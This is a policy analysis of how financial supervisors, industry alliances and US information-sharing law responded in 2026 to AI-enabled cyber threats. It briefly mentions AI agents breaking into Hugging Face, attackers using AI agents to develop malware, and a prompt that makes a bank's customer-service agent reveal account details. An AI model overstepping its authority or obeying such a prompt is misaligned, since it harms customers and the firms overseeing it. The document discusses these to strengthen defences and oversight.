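### Energy, water, health and telecoms

Outside finance, the most visible American effort comes from industry, partly because the federal government had reduced its role. According to CyberMaterial, during 2025 the Trump administration cut staff at CISA and abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), through which companies and officials had coordinated for years. In May 2026 the Department of Homeland Security was still working on a replacement, which became ANCHOR-CI.

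JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and other companies formed the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI) in February 2026, two months before Mythos. It grew out of a working group of executives that had advised the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. Its biggest goal is to change how the US plans for a major cyber crisis, according to *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026).

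Most existing bodies cover one sector, while ACI studies what sectors need from one another. A power company relies on telecoms to run its grid, and telecoms need power. ACI planned to spend 18 months examining technologies that many sectors share, such as GPS satellites and undersea cables, and writing procedures for emergencies that hit several sectors at once. It also planned to pass information to government, advise on legislation, and test regionally how companies restore service together. It was working with CISA to add cross-sector cooperation to the agency's incident response playbooks.

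This work is sensible, but slow compared with the threat. The 18 months, counted from May 2026, end in late 2027. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare. The signatories expected hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of them sell AI models or security services, so they benefit when customers worry, but their estimate is close to what AISI's figures on open-weight models imply.

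Dimon seems to have reached a similar view. From July he personally urged the heads of other banks and IT companies to join an expanded ACI with more emphasis on AI, two unnamed sources told Reuters. CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks* reports that the outreach covered more than 40 companies, including water suppliers, utilities, airlines and railways. Cyberattacks on water systems in Minnesota and other states had made the need more pressing. One source expected the new ACI to be fully working by the end of the year. As of August, it had not disclosed any results.

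The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) announced on 29 September that it was expanding. T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response* puts its membership at nearly 50 companies in six sectors, including the utilities Duke Energy, NextEra Energy and the Southern Company. Chief executives from six more sectors joined on 25 November, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*. One of those sectors was healthcare, so hospitals gained a place in the alliance more than seven months after the Treasury meeting.

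ACI published guidance for chief executives the same day. Its main advice is in the title of Geller (2026), *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*. In an accompanying release, ACI warns that companies are replacing and repairing systems at an unprecedented rate and that every change can cause an outage, so it recommends careful testing and staged rollouts. This is in tension with CMORG's call for fixes within days or hours. A firm can do some of both by deciding in advance which flaws justify an emergency fix and by practising how to reverse a change that goes wrong. But a power company that can't restart its control systems at will has less freedom to make changes than a bank that can close its app on a Sunday night.

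Brian Harrell, a former senior CISA official, has pointed out that an industry group without federal oversight has no access of its own to government intelligence, so its members might learn of a foreign attack late. Such a group also lacks the antitrust immunity that protected earlier cooperation. Competitors who agree on how to treat a supplier, even for good security reasons, may worry that a court will see the agreement as collusion.

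In May, ACI was considering applications from companies with resources to contribute, a condition that large utilities can meet much more easily than small-town water companies. It has since said that it expects to add companies "small and large". If attackers look for the weakest water systems, an alliance of large, well-resourced companies will not help much until it reaches those systems.

Telecoms companies have been in ACI from the start, but cooperation with AI developers still seems to be at an early stage. At a panel in Washington on 1 December with speakers from Comcast and OpenAI, technology and policy experts urged closer cooperation between AI developers and infrastructure providers, according to *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026).

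### Exercises and stress tests

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented incident, decide what they would do at each stage and see where their plans fail. CISA held two on AI in 2024 with companies, federal agencies and international partners. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, they dealt with incidents involving an AI-enabled system. If someone tampered with an AI tool that an electricity company uses to manage its network, for example, the company, the tool's developer and the government would each know part of what had happened. The exercises explored how such groups might share what they know.

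CISA wanted to turn the lessons into a playbook for such incidents. AI companies and infrastructure operators tried out a draft at the second exercise, which is a better test than circulating it for comment. CISA's account states the aims of the exercises but reports no findings. The exercises also covered a different emergency from the one that worried Bessent and Powell. A model like Mythos can attack a bank that uses no AI, and the bank might not know AI was involved.

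The G7 countries finished a large exercise on 18 May 2026, six weeks after the Treasury meeting. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities responded to a simulated cyberattack on all seven countries at once. They tested improvements to incident response, recovery and crisis communication that earlier exercises had suggested, and the G7 has decided to hold such exercises more often. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE) Press Release* (2026) reports that the exercise was a success but gives no findings, and its description of the simulated attack does not mention AI.

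It also lists only public authorities. Private companies took part in the previous exercise, in 2024, alongside 23 authorities, according to the Banque de France. Exercises among officials are useful because officials need to agree on what to tell the public and which authority leads. But in a real attack the banks disconnect systems and restore accounts, and an exercise without them can't show how long that takes.

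Cyber Europe 2026, which focused on transport, is a better example of a mixed exercise. According to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*, participants faced simulated attacks on ports and railways that halted cargo and stopped cross-border trains, as well as ransomware at transport authorities and leaked passenger data. Public officials and private-sector specialists took part, including some from Britain and Ukraine. The Brussels Times' *Rail and port attacks drive EU’s first cyber defence test* (2026) reports that this was the first EU-wide trial of the bloc's 2025 plan for cyber crises and also tested the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve, which helps respond to incidents. The scenario does not depend on AI, but a railway has to restart its trains after an attack whether a person or an AI wrote the exploit.

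Supervisors can also test firms individually. The European Central Bank's cyber resilience stress tests cover both whether a bank can withstand an attack and whether it could keep delivering critical services through a severe disruption. Testing for continuity suits the present threat because frontier models make it more likely that some attacks will succeed. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority is developing a new framework with banks for testing response and recovery, which has no results yet. It has also encouraged banks to add AI-driven attacks to their own scenarios.

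Testing each bank separately can miss the most serious problem, which is that many banks might rely on the same security consultants or cloud provider to recover. Ten banks could each have a plan that would work if only one of them were attacked but would fail if all ten needed help at once. The Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for CBEST and STAR-FS, its existing schemes for testing firms' cyber defences. According to UK Finance, the scenarios would emphasise simultaneous disruption at many firms and shorter response times. These tests would reflect the danger from frontier models more closely than any of the other exercises.

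### Did any of it make firms safer?

The strongest argument for the Treasury meeting is that, within about ten days, chief executives of large US banks said they were working with a test version of Mythos. They included Morgan Stanley's Pick, one of the five Bloomberg named, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. BNY was also testing the model, and Citigroup's finance chief spoke of the urgency the situation required.

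But the banks had other reasons to act. On the day of the meeting, Anthropic announced that its model could break into every major operating system and browser. JPMorgan already had access to the model. An executive at a large bank in Europe, where no such meeting had taken place, told the Financial Times that his bank was also asking Anthropic for it. This suggests that the news alone was enough to interest large banks. American banks got access sooner, perhaps partly because of the meeting, Anthropic's existing relationships or the government's wishes.

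The meeting may have had more effect inside the banks. A security chief who has spent years asking for a larger budget is in a stronger position once the chief executive has heard the same thing from the chair of the Federal Reserve. That effect would be valuable but would leave hardly any public evidence.

Without CMORG and the Australian roundtables, the British guidance and the Australian checklist would not exist in their present form. The authorities have published no figures that would settle whether firms now repair their systems faster. CMORG asks firms to report their exposure to flaws and how quickly they fix them. Supervisors could publish the averages without naming firms, and compare members with similar firms outside the group. Better firms may be more likely to join, though, which would account for part of any difference.

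A meeting takes little effort, so it can be worth holding even if it achieves little. The risk is that officials and bankers leave reassured, as the statement of 22 April suggests they did in London, and put off more demanding and expensive work such as replacing old systems.

### Secrecy and the firms outside the room

Officials have reasons to meet in private. A bank chief is unlikely to admit a serious weakness in front of reporters, and a published list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Customers might move their money if they learned that regulators were worried about their bank.

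None of these reasons applies to general lessons. The Australian supervisors kept their roundtables closed but published the conclusions. The Bank of England also meets outside experts through its Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and it publishes the minutes. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of how far British finance depends on a few AI providers, even though the subject is sensitive. A meeting about unfixed flaws needs more discretion, but the US Treasury could still have published a page of advice for the thousands of banks it hadn't invited.

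European complaints in April were mostly about access. Regulators and executives told the Financial Times that they knew little about what Mythos had found, because most of them could not test it. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said that his agency was only beginning to work out its response, although it had already been hiring cyber specialists. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said that everybody wanted a framework for such cases but none existed. Attending meetings at the Treasury would not have given them access, since the model belonged to Anthropic. But American officials knew more than their European counterparts about a danger to software that both sides use. Some regulators doubted that governments would coordinate, given the state of international relations.

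Smaller American banks had a similar grievance, because the Treasury invited only systemically important banks. That makes sense if a few large firms account for most of the risk to everyone else, but less so if attackers go after a small bank with old software. On 1 May Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told a government roundtable on AI and cybersecurity that supervisors should talk regularly with banks of all sizes.

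Software and cloud companies are perhaps the most important participants missing from bankers' meetings, because they write the patches everyone is waiting for. CMORG reserves no places for them in its target membership, although it advises firms to involve their suppliers early. Japan's group and ACI both include technology firms. If a bank learns at such a meeting that a supplier needs three weeks to fix a critical flaw, it can make other arrangements before an attack. It can't do that if it only hears from other banks that they have the same problem.

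## Supervisors' letters and what they ask firms to do

After a meeting, each bank decides for itself what to do next, but its supervisor can follow up with a letter saying what it wants the bank to do, and later check whether the bank has done it. Between April and July 2026, authorities in Australia, Britain, Hong Kong and the euro area all published such requests about frontier AI. They relied on supervisory expectations, which are a supervisor's published views of what firms should do. Examiners use these expectations to judge whether a firm has met existing rules, but the expectations don't create new ones.

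### From a letter to a penalty

On 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, who chairs the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote to the chief executives of the large banks that the ECB supervises. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she asked each bank to assess how the new threat affected it and to submit an action plan by 31 October.

Buch holds the board primarily responsible, so the old payments system is now the directors' concern as well as the engineers'. The directors have to consider whether the bank has enough money and staff to deal with it. The bank then assesses its own weaknesses and writes the plan, which has to include concrete measures, the people responsible and a timetable. The plan goes to the Joint Supervisory Team, the officials who examine the bank throughout the year. If the bank proposes to replace the system by 2029,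 they may ask why the work can't finish by 2028, or what will protect the system in the meantime.

If the answers are poor, the officials can record a formal finding, and the ECB can order the bank to correct the weakness. Buch said in November that the ECB follows up more closely on more serious deficiencies, according to Reuters' *EZB* (2026). If a bank does not fix serious deficiencies, the ECB moves on to enforcement, according to *EZB* in the Austrian magazine trend.

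Only the first few steps are voluntary. The board can decide how seriously to take the letter, and the bank can choose which measures to propose. Although InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026) reported that the ECB planned no penalties for banks that failed to comply, in practice a bank can hardly refuse to send a plan by the deadline, because the people asking for it also grade the bank. The content of the plan remains negotiable until the ECB orders a correction. Some of the work was compulsory from the start, because Buch based her requests on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that already binds financial firms.

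Supervisors can also make a badly run bank hold more capital. The ECB sets individual capital requirements in the same annual review in which it grades each bank's technology risks. In 2026 it gave 14 banks binding requirements of this kind to limit their borrowing rather than to punish weak cyber security. Extra capital helps a bank absorb a loss but doesn't fix a weakness such as an unpatched server, so the requirement is mainly useful as a threat.

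The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, was more open about what might follow its requests. In its letter of 30 April, APRA (2026) warned that it would take "stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, pursue enforcement" against firms that did not manage AI risks adequately for their size and complexity. APRA said in its press release that it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage".

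*APRA's AI letter*, an analysis by the law firm Clayton Utz, argues that APRA's expectations now go materially beyond the wording of its three relevant binding standards. Law firms have a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is persuasive because APRA's letter lists in detail what a firm should have, such as an inventory of its AI tools. An enforcement case would probably still have to rest on the older standards, with the list serving as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.

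### The main texts compared

The four texts differ most in whether they set a deadline.

| Text | Addressees | Main request | Deadline | Legal backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRA letter, 30 April | All firms that APRA regulates | Improve boards' understanding of AI, controls, patching and supplier checks | None | Existing binding standards, with a warning of enforcement |
| Joint statement by the Bank of England, FCA and Treasury, 15 May | British financial firms | Act on governance, software flaws, suppliers, network protection and recovery | None | Existing rules; the authorities disclaimed any new expectations |
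| Hong Kong Monetary Authority circular, June | Banks | Review defences and strengthen response and recovery | None reported | The authority's existing supervision of banks |
| ECB letter, 7 July | Chief executives of about 110 large banks | Write an action plan and fix known weaknesses | 31 October | DORA and the ECB's existing supervisory powers |

Unlike the other three letters, APRA's has only a short part on attackers who use frontier models. It draws on a review of how selected large firms were using AI in late 2025, months before Mythos. Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, addressed the danger from such attackers more directly on 8 May. The law firm Ashurst reports that ASIC told firms not to wait for advanced AI tools before improving their cyber security.

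The Hong Kong Monetary Authority asked banks to review their defences on the assumption that attackers can now work at machine scale and speed. Crisanto and colleagues also describe two Canadian bulletins on technology risk and a South African notice about continuous monitoring and the role of boards. They find that authorities mostly ask for the same things.

The ECB went furthest. *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, by another law firm, A&O Shearman, calls the ECB's letter a material escalation. On the day Buch sent the letter, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called her warning "sensible" but preferred to get people "in a room" to share what they knew about vulnerabilities. "It's not about issuing edicts," he told reporters, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve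 spoke the same day in favour of a lighter touch for lower-risk uses of AI.

In return, Buch postponed an annual questionnaire about technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and said that the ECB would consider changing inspections and other work case by case. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for large banks, had asked for more in *Frontier AI* (2026), a letter it sent to the ECB in May. It wanted the ECB to cancel that year's questionnaire and to delay both inspections and certain penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. Banks would have liked to delay inspections in any year. But the specialists who answer an inspector's questions are often the same people who would otherwise be repairing systems, and asking them for another plan without removing other work could have slowed the repairs.

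### What firms are supposed to do

Supervisors first ask boards to take charge. APRA found that many directors did not yet know enough about AI to challenge their executives, and that boards relied too heavily on presentations from AI vendors. It wants directors to understand the technology well enough to set a strategy, and to agree in advance on the warning signs that should trigger action. Buch asks boards to check whether their firms have enough money, staff and tools to patch faster. Boards need to be involved because some of the slowest repairs depend on decisions that a security team can't make, such as closing a service for a night or paying to replace an old system.

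Buch also wants banks to identify the technology they use, including software from other companies and open-source components, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. If a database maker announces a critical flaw, a bank with a complete list can start repairing the affected machines immediately instead of having to find them first. APRA found a different problem, which was that some employees were using AI outside the approved controls. Its inventory helps with this by covering AI tools and what staff use them for.

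Buch suggests that banks first patch the equipment at the edge of their networks, which outsiders can reach, and then cloud and internal systems, especially the critical ones and those that provide security. Buch also says banks should prepare for more frequent and numerous patches, employ enough people to install them, and have contracts with technology suppliers that allow for emergency changes. APRA found that firms' timetables for patching and for correcting settings did not consistently match the faster threat.

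Suppliers are harder to deal with. Buch reminds banks that they remain fully accountable for risks from services they outsource, and asks them to check whether their suppliers are ready for a faster flow of flaws and patches. In Australia, APRA found that some firms depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI, and that few firms had tested how they would leave or replace a critical provider. By late June, after the US government had cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's newest models, APRA was also warning that a decision by a foreign government could interrupt an important business process. A bank can reduce this risk by keeping an alternative ready, but it has much less power to make a large cloud company patch faster, and sending the company a questionnaire doesn't increase that power.

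In her remaining requests, Buch tells banks to expect attackers to get through their outer defences, and to divide their networks into segments so that an intruder can't move freely. She suggests that they keep checking users, devices and programs even after letting them in. She also asks them to test their backups and rehearse for fast, high-volume attacks, including ones that exploit a zero-day or disable a cloud service.

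British supervisors have been encouraging the largest banks to go further and examine "bare metal" recovery, which means maintaining a system independent of the bank's main technology that can take over if attackers compromise the main one. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based largely on six unnamed people, describes this as expensive. It is also the request most likely to suffer from free-riding, because customers and other banks share the benefit if payments keep working.

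### Finding flaws faster than firms can fix them

The FCA followed up the May joint statement by asking several firms how they were responding. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, the firms found frontier models most useful when combined with specialist tools, human expertise and a reliable way of checking results. Without these, the models produced long lists of flaws that were technically possible but hard to confirm or prioritise.

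Firms also reported that confirmed flaws put considerable pressure on the engineers who repair systems and on the procedures for approving changes. Suppose a bank's engineers can fix 60 flaws a week and the bank used to find 50. If a frontier model now finds 120 a week, the backlog grows by 60 a week and reaches 600 after ten weeks. Finding these flaws doesn't make the bank weaker, since they already existed, but a better scanner will do little to make it safer until the bank can repair more of them, or at least choose better which to repair first.

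Choosing which flaws to fix first has also become harder. Security teams often start with those rated most severe, but firms told the FCA that frontier models can combine several lower-rated flaws into a route for an attack. Firms are therefore starting to consider how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and which services it would affect. This makes sense, but it takes more skilled work per flaw, and these firms are short of skilled workers.

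The FCA's evidence is limited to what firms chose to tell it, and the summary gives no average repair times. But firms have little reason to exaggerate their difficulties to a regulator, and their account fits Verizon's figures on unpatched critical flaws.

The list of flaws in a bank's repair backlog is among the most sensitive data it holds, so AFME asked the ECB to limit its questions to aggregate information. It also wanted more assurance that the ECB's own systems were secure. Banks have other reasons to prefer fewer questions, but AFME is right about this risk, because an authority that stored the detailed weaknesses of 110 banks in one place would be an attractive target for attackers.

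### When a hurried patch causes the outage

Patching faster also raises the risk of outages. Engineers reduce this risk by testing each patch on a copy of the system, but attackers can exploit the flaw during the days that testing takes.

A made-up example shows how frontier models change the balance between testing a patch and installing it immediately. Suppose a breach would cost a bank 100, an outage caused by a bad patch would cost 20, and ten days of testing would cut the chance of such an outage from 5% to 1%. Testing then saves 0.8 on average. If attackers have a 0.05% chance of exploiting the unpatched flaw on any given day, waiting ten days costs about 0.5 on average, so the bank should test. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, waiting costs almost 10, and the bank should install the patch at once.

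Whether to test a patch before installing it still depends on the firm. If a failed patch at a power company would cost 300, testing would save 12, which is more than the cost of waiting. The company should test the patch and, until it is ready, disconnect the system from the internet or protect it in some other way. The same applies to a bank's core payment system if an outage would be very costly.

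Supervisors make the choice harder if they criticise banks for outages as well as for slow patching. AFME therefore asked the ECB to accept that banks might need to tolerate more downtime, and to make sure that the officials examining each bank knew this. Buch partly met the request by telling banks to review their tolerance thresholds, including those affected by more frequent patching, and to adopt procedures that allow quick repairs "while maintaining operational stability", but she did not say how much downtime the ECB would accept. A cautious bank may therefore test patches for longer than it should, because customers and supervisors notice outages immediately but don't see the breaches that quicker patching prevents.

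AFME also wanted the ECB to explain any change privately, in case a public announcement undermined confidence in the financial system. The worry is reasonable, but customers who face frequent unexplained outages may lose confidence too. A bank could tell them in advance that it sometimes has to close its app at short notice for security repairs.

Crisanto and colleagues report that the Bank of England, in its *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026, thought the outcome of the contest between attackers and defenders would depend on how far the technology improves, how quickly attackers get access to frontier models, and how quickly firms find and fix vulnerabilities. Banks control only the last of these, so supervisors keep pressing them on it despite the risk of outages.

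### Questions about banks' own AI agents

US supervisors have relied more on questioning banks than on a public letter with a deadline. By October 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation were asking banks of all sizes about their use of advanced AI, according to Khaleej Times. All three declined to comment.

The questions concentrate on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Regulators want to know whether banks use agents to identify threats and respond to them, and whether they use technology developed in China. They also ask:

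- what limits a bank places on its agents, and what stops them from exceeding their authority
- who monitors and approves what the agents do
- whether people are still involved in important decisions
- whether the bank can trace an agent's decisions afterwards
- how it would shut an agent down

These questions are about trouble the bank itself might cause, whereas Buch's letter is mainly about outside attackers. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why both matter. APRA had already found that firms' access controls had not adapted to AI agents. Firms often relied on telling staff what they may use AI tools for, or on detecting misuse afterwards. It is safer to give an agent an account that can't open the payments database than to tell it to stay out.

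These safeguards conflict somewhat with the demand for speed. If a person has to approve everything a defensive agent does, the bank loses much of the time the agent saves, but without any approval the agent may misread an alarm and disconnect a healthy payment system. Crisanto and colleagues suggest requiring human approval for high-impact actions, along with activity logs and a reliable way to stop an agent. This seems a sensible compromise. For example, a bank could let an agent block a suspicious login by itself but require approval before it disconnects a payment system.

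US regulators were still gathering information in October and not yet telling banks what to do. But an examiner's questions can change behaviour too. A bank that has to admit it can't shut down its agents will probably try to have a better answer next time.

### What the ECB found at the banks

Buch promised to compare the action plans, look for common problems and share the conclusions with the banks. The ECB's annual review, published on 19 November, shows how much the banks had to fix, but it was a separate exercise and can't be read as a judgement on the plans.

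The ECB's review covered 108 banks. It found deficiencies in cyber security, supplier risk and technology controls at 92% of them, according to *EZB*, a Dow Jones report (Bentzien, 2026). Almost three-quarters of the banks received poor supervisory scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). The 92% figure doesn't separate serious gaps from small ones, and a supervisor that looks hard enough will find something to improve at almost any bank.

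However, only 12% of the new corrective measures the ECB imposed in 2026 concerned operational risk, the category that includes technology failures, while 33% concerned credit risk. The measures applied to 78 banks, and their total number fell by about half. This is surprising, since operational and technology risks were among the areas with the weakest scores. Part of the reason is that the ECB had reformed its review to concentrate on the most severe problems. Many banks may also have been working through older orders, which Buch had told them in July to complete without delay. The published figures also can't rule out that the ECB was too lenient.

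More checks should follow. For 2027–29, the ECB plans on-site inspections of cyber security and outside suppliers, penetration tests under DORA, and a study of AI-driven threats, according to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar*. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has created a division for "IT spotlight" inspections, which examine one issue and are much quicker than a full review. Such visits are valuable because an action plan describes only what a bank intends to do, and banks tend to sound well prepared on paper. In October, a Reuters source who described supervisors' requests to euro-area banks said that significant gaps remained at some firms. Another said that banks in Britain were so far doing a good job of finding and patching flaws, though unnamed sources' opinions are weak evidence.

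### Are the existing rules enough?

Crisanto and colleagues argue that financial authorities "do not have to start from a blank page". Under existing international standards, boards should set targets for recovering from cyber incidents, and banks should identify their critical operations and everything those operations depend on. Buch similarly describes the risks as mostly old ones arriving faster and on a larger scale. If that is right, firms mainly need to do familiar things more quickly.

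Using existing rules also saves time. APRA sent its letter 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the ECB followed in three months, far sooner than a legislature could have passed a new law. Rules written specifically for Mythos might already have looked out of date when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

One objection is that the expectations are vague. APRA wants "timely" patching and Buch wants banks to "accelerate" it, but neither gives a number of days. Buch describes the specific actions in her annex as "for consideration". A bank that takes ten days to repair a critical flaw can't tell from these texts whether that is fast enough. But a single deadline would be too long for a website under attack and too short for a delicate payment system. Supervisors could instead ask each bank to set its own maximum repair time for each type of system and to report how often repairs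 take longer. The ECB could also use the action plans to show each bank how it compares with similar banks.

Expectations also vary between countries. In July, a bank with offices in Frankfurt, London and New York had a fixed deadline from one central bank and gentler advice from the other two. By October the difference was smaller. American examiners were asking detailed questions, and British supervisors were pressing for some of the most expensive recovery systems, though they still intended to work with the industry and avoid new requirements. Different methods may be useful for a while, since nobody knows which works best. They become a problem if a shared supplier delays repairs for customers whose supervisors ask the fewest questions.

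The most serious objection is that supervisors can write only to the firms they supervise. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a warning alongside Buch's letter. In it, the ESRB calls for a coordinated response that includes AI developers, software companies and the people who maintain open-source code. Most of them don't answer to a bank supervisor. Banks also depend on electricity, telecoms, water and transport, so AFME asked the ECB to urge the authorities responsible for those sectors to act as well.

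Letters to individual firms are also poorly suited to a disruption that hits many firms at once. Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reported in August that the EU's supervisory authorities had warned that an AI-related disruption could spread to the wider economy if it lasted several days or struck multiple institutions at the same time. The ESRB's scenarios include coordinated attacks on payment systems, made worse by false rumours. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system, has said that differences in countries' laws and cyber capabilities can help such disruptions spread across borders.

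The ECB could read the action plans together to find out whether too many banks rely on the same company to recover, a problem that tests of individual banks can miss. It could then ask some of those banks to make other arrangements. No one can do the same for a group of hospitals or water companies unless an authority has asked for their plans.

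## Sharing threat information and the law that protects it

When attackers break into a bank, its competitors can learn about it only from that bank or from someone it has told. The warning has to travel quickly, because an attacker with a cheap AI tool can try the same method on hundreds of other firms the same day.

US law mostly lets firms decide whether to pass such warnings on. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing act) protects firms that share them from several kinds of legal risk. Congress has let it lapse twice since September 2025, and the latest extension ends on 11 December 2026.

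### From one victim to many firms

In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices with weak passwords and no second login check. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, notes in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that the attacker reportedly used passwords stolen in earlier incidents.

Suppose a bank is hit in the same way. Its security team will probably find the internet address the attacker logged in from, a website that a malicious program contacted, and a digital fingerprint that identifies the program's file. These clues, which security staff call indicators, suggest that an attack is coming, is under way or has already succeeded.

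The bank has to remove personal information before sharing the indicators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The act protects firms from liability for disclosing personal information related to a threat, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The bank would therefore delete the names and balances of customers whose accounts the attacker accessed, but it could probably keep the email address the attacker used to trick an employee.

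The bank can send its report to CISA, to an ISAC or directly to other companies. A bank that worries about its reputation may prefer its ISAC, which can warn the other members without naming the victim. The ISAC can also forward the information to the government.

The bank then marks the report under the Traffic Light Protocol, a widely used set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass something on:

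- **Red:** only the people who receive it directly.
- **Amber with the word "strict":** people in the recipient's own organisation who need it.
- **Amber:** the same people, plus the organisation's clients who need it.
- **Green:** the wider community, such as other banks, but not the public.
- **Clear:** anyone.

These labels are a convention among security staff and have no legal force of their own. They help victims speak openly, but a strict label can keep a warning from people who could act on it. If the bank marks everything red, the person who receives the report may not be able to give the attacker's address to the engineer who could block it. The bank could instead label the address green and the account of how its defences failed red.

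Some recipients can act on the report without reading it. Under the government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme, a firm signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. The government's server then sends indicators directly to that equipment, which can block an address automatically. Other firms search their old records for signs of the same attacker.

Government agencies rather than companies supply most of the indicators in the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some are unclassified indicators from classified operations. A purely private group such as the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure lacks this source.

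An agency that hears from many victims can also notice patterns that no single victim could. If ten water companies report the same strange login, for example, they are probably facing a campaign. After attacks on water systems in several states in July 2026, Tatyana Bolton of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, argued that shared information lets officials spot such patterns and warn the next targets (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026).

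In January 2025, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which it had tried out in its 2024 exercises. The playbook is voluntary and meant for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the agency plans with companies and foreign governments. It covers how members can report incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems, what protects the information they share, and what CISA does with a report when it receives one.

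Like those exercises, the playbook mainly covers incidents involving a firm's own AI systems. A bank whose payments server is attacked by a frontier model can report ordinary indicators, such as the address the attack came from, and other banks can block that address whether or not anyone knows AI was involved.

### Clues that go stale

GAO also describes a case from June 2026 in which attackers set up AI agents to develop malware. The agents looked for new techniques in published security research, tested them against different security products and reported the results. Attackers with such a system can easily produce a new version of a program once defenders recognise the old one, so a shared fingerprint probably stays useful for less time than it used to.

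Suppose attackers use an internet address for 48 hours and then move on. If the first victim's lawyers take 36 hours to approve its report, other firms can block the address for only the last 12 hours, even if the report is then delivered automatically. If approval takes 2 hours, they can block it for 46.

A description of the attacker's method stays useful for longer than a list of the attacker's addresses. If the bank explains that the attacker persuaded the help desk to reset a password, other firms can tighten their own help desk checks, which helps even if the attacker changes address. But somebody has to read the description and decide what to change, which is harder for a small water company than for a large bank with a team of analysts. A good report therefore needs both, and the bank may do best to send the addresses first and the explanation later.

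### What the act gives a firm

Company lawyers may have many reasons to delay a report, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses most of them, according to the Congressional Research Service and Perkins Coie.

| What the lawyer fears | What the act does |
|---|---|
| Somebody sues the firm for monitoring its systems or sharing what it found | Protects the firm from liability for activities that the act authorises |
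| A court treats cooperation between competitors as collusion | Exempts the sharing of cybersecurity information from antitrust liability |
| A journalist or rival asks an agency for the report under public-records law | Exempts the report from federal and state disclosure laws |
| The firm gives up legal privilege or trade-secret protection by sharing | Preserves both |
| An agency uses the report against the firm for some other purpose | Limits federal agencies to using it for cybersecurity purposes |

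The law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) emphasises another benefit of the act, that it overrides conflicting state laws. A bank with customers in fifty states would otherwise have to consider fifty sets of rules before sending a list of internet addresses, and the list would lose value during the delay.

The limit on how agencies use information matters particularly to banks, which may hesitate to tell one agency about a weakness if they expect another to use the admission in an enforcement case. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* lists protection against regulatory use among the act's safeguards.

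These protections apply only if the firm is sharing threat indicators or defensive measures (ways of detecting or stopping an attack) and has removed the personal information. Two banks that discussed their prices at a cybersecurity meeting would get no antitrust protection. The act also does not excuse the breach itself, so customers could still sue a bank for failing to protect their money, even if it had promptly warned everyone else.

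The act also does not reward firms for sharing threat information. It removes much of the legal risk, but firms still have an incentive to rely on what others share without contributing themselves.

### Does a 2015 law cover AI?

The act doesn't mention AI specifically. The Congressional Research Service points out that the act's definitions also don't explicitly cover two kinds of equipment that attackers have targeted: operational technology, which controls physical processes in places such as dams and power plants, and edge devices, such as the routers that connect one network to another.

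The old definitions probably work well enough for the kind of attack that worried the Treasury in April 2026, because Mythos Preview attacks software and such attacks leave familiar traces. The definitions are harder to apply to information about AI systems themselves. For example, a bank might discover a prompt that causes its AI customer-service agent to reveal account details. Other banks with the same agent would want to know about it, but a cautious lawyer might wonder whether a sentence in plain English counts as a threat indicator.

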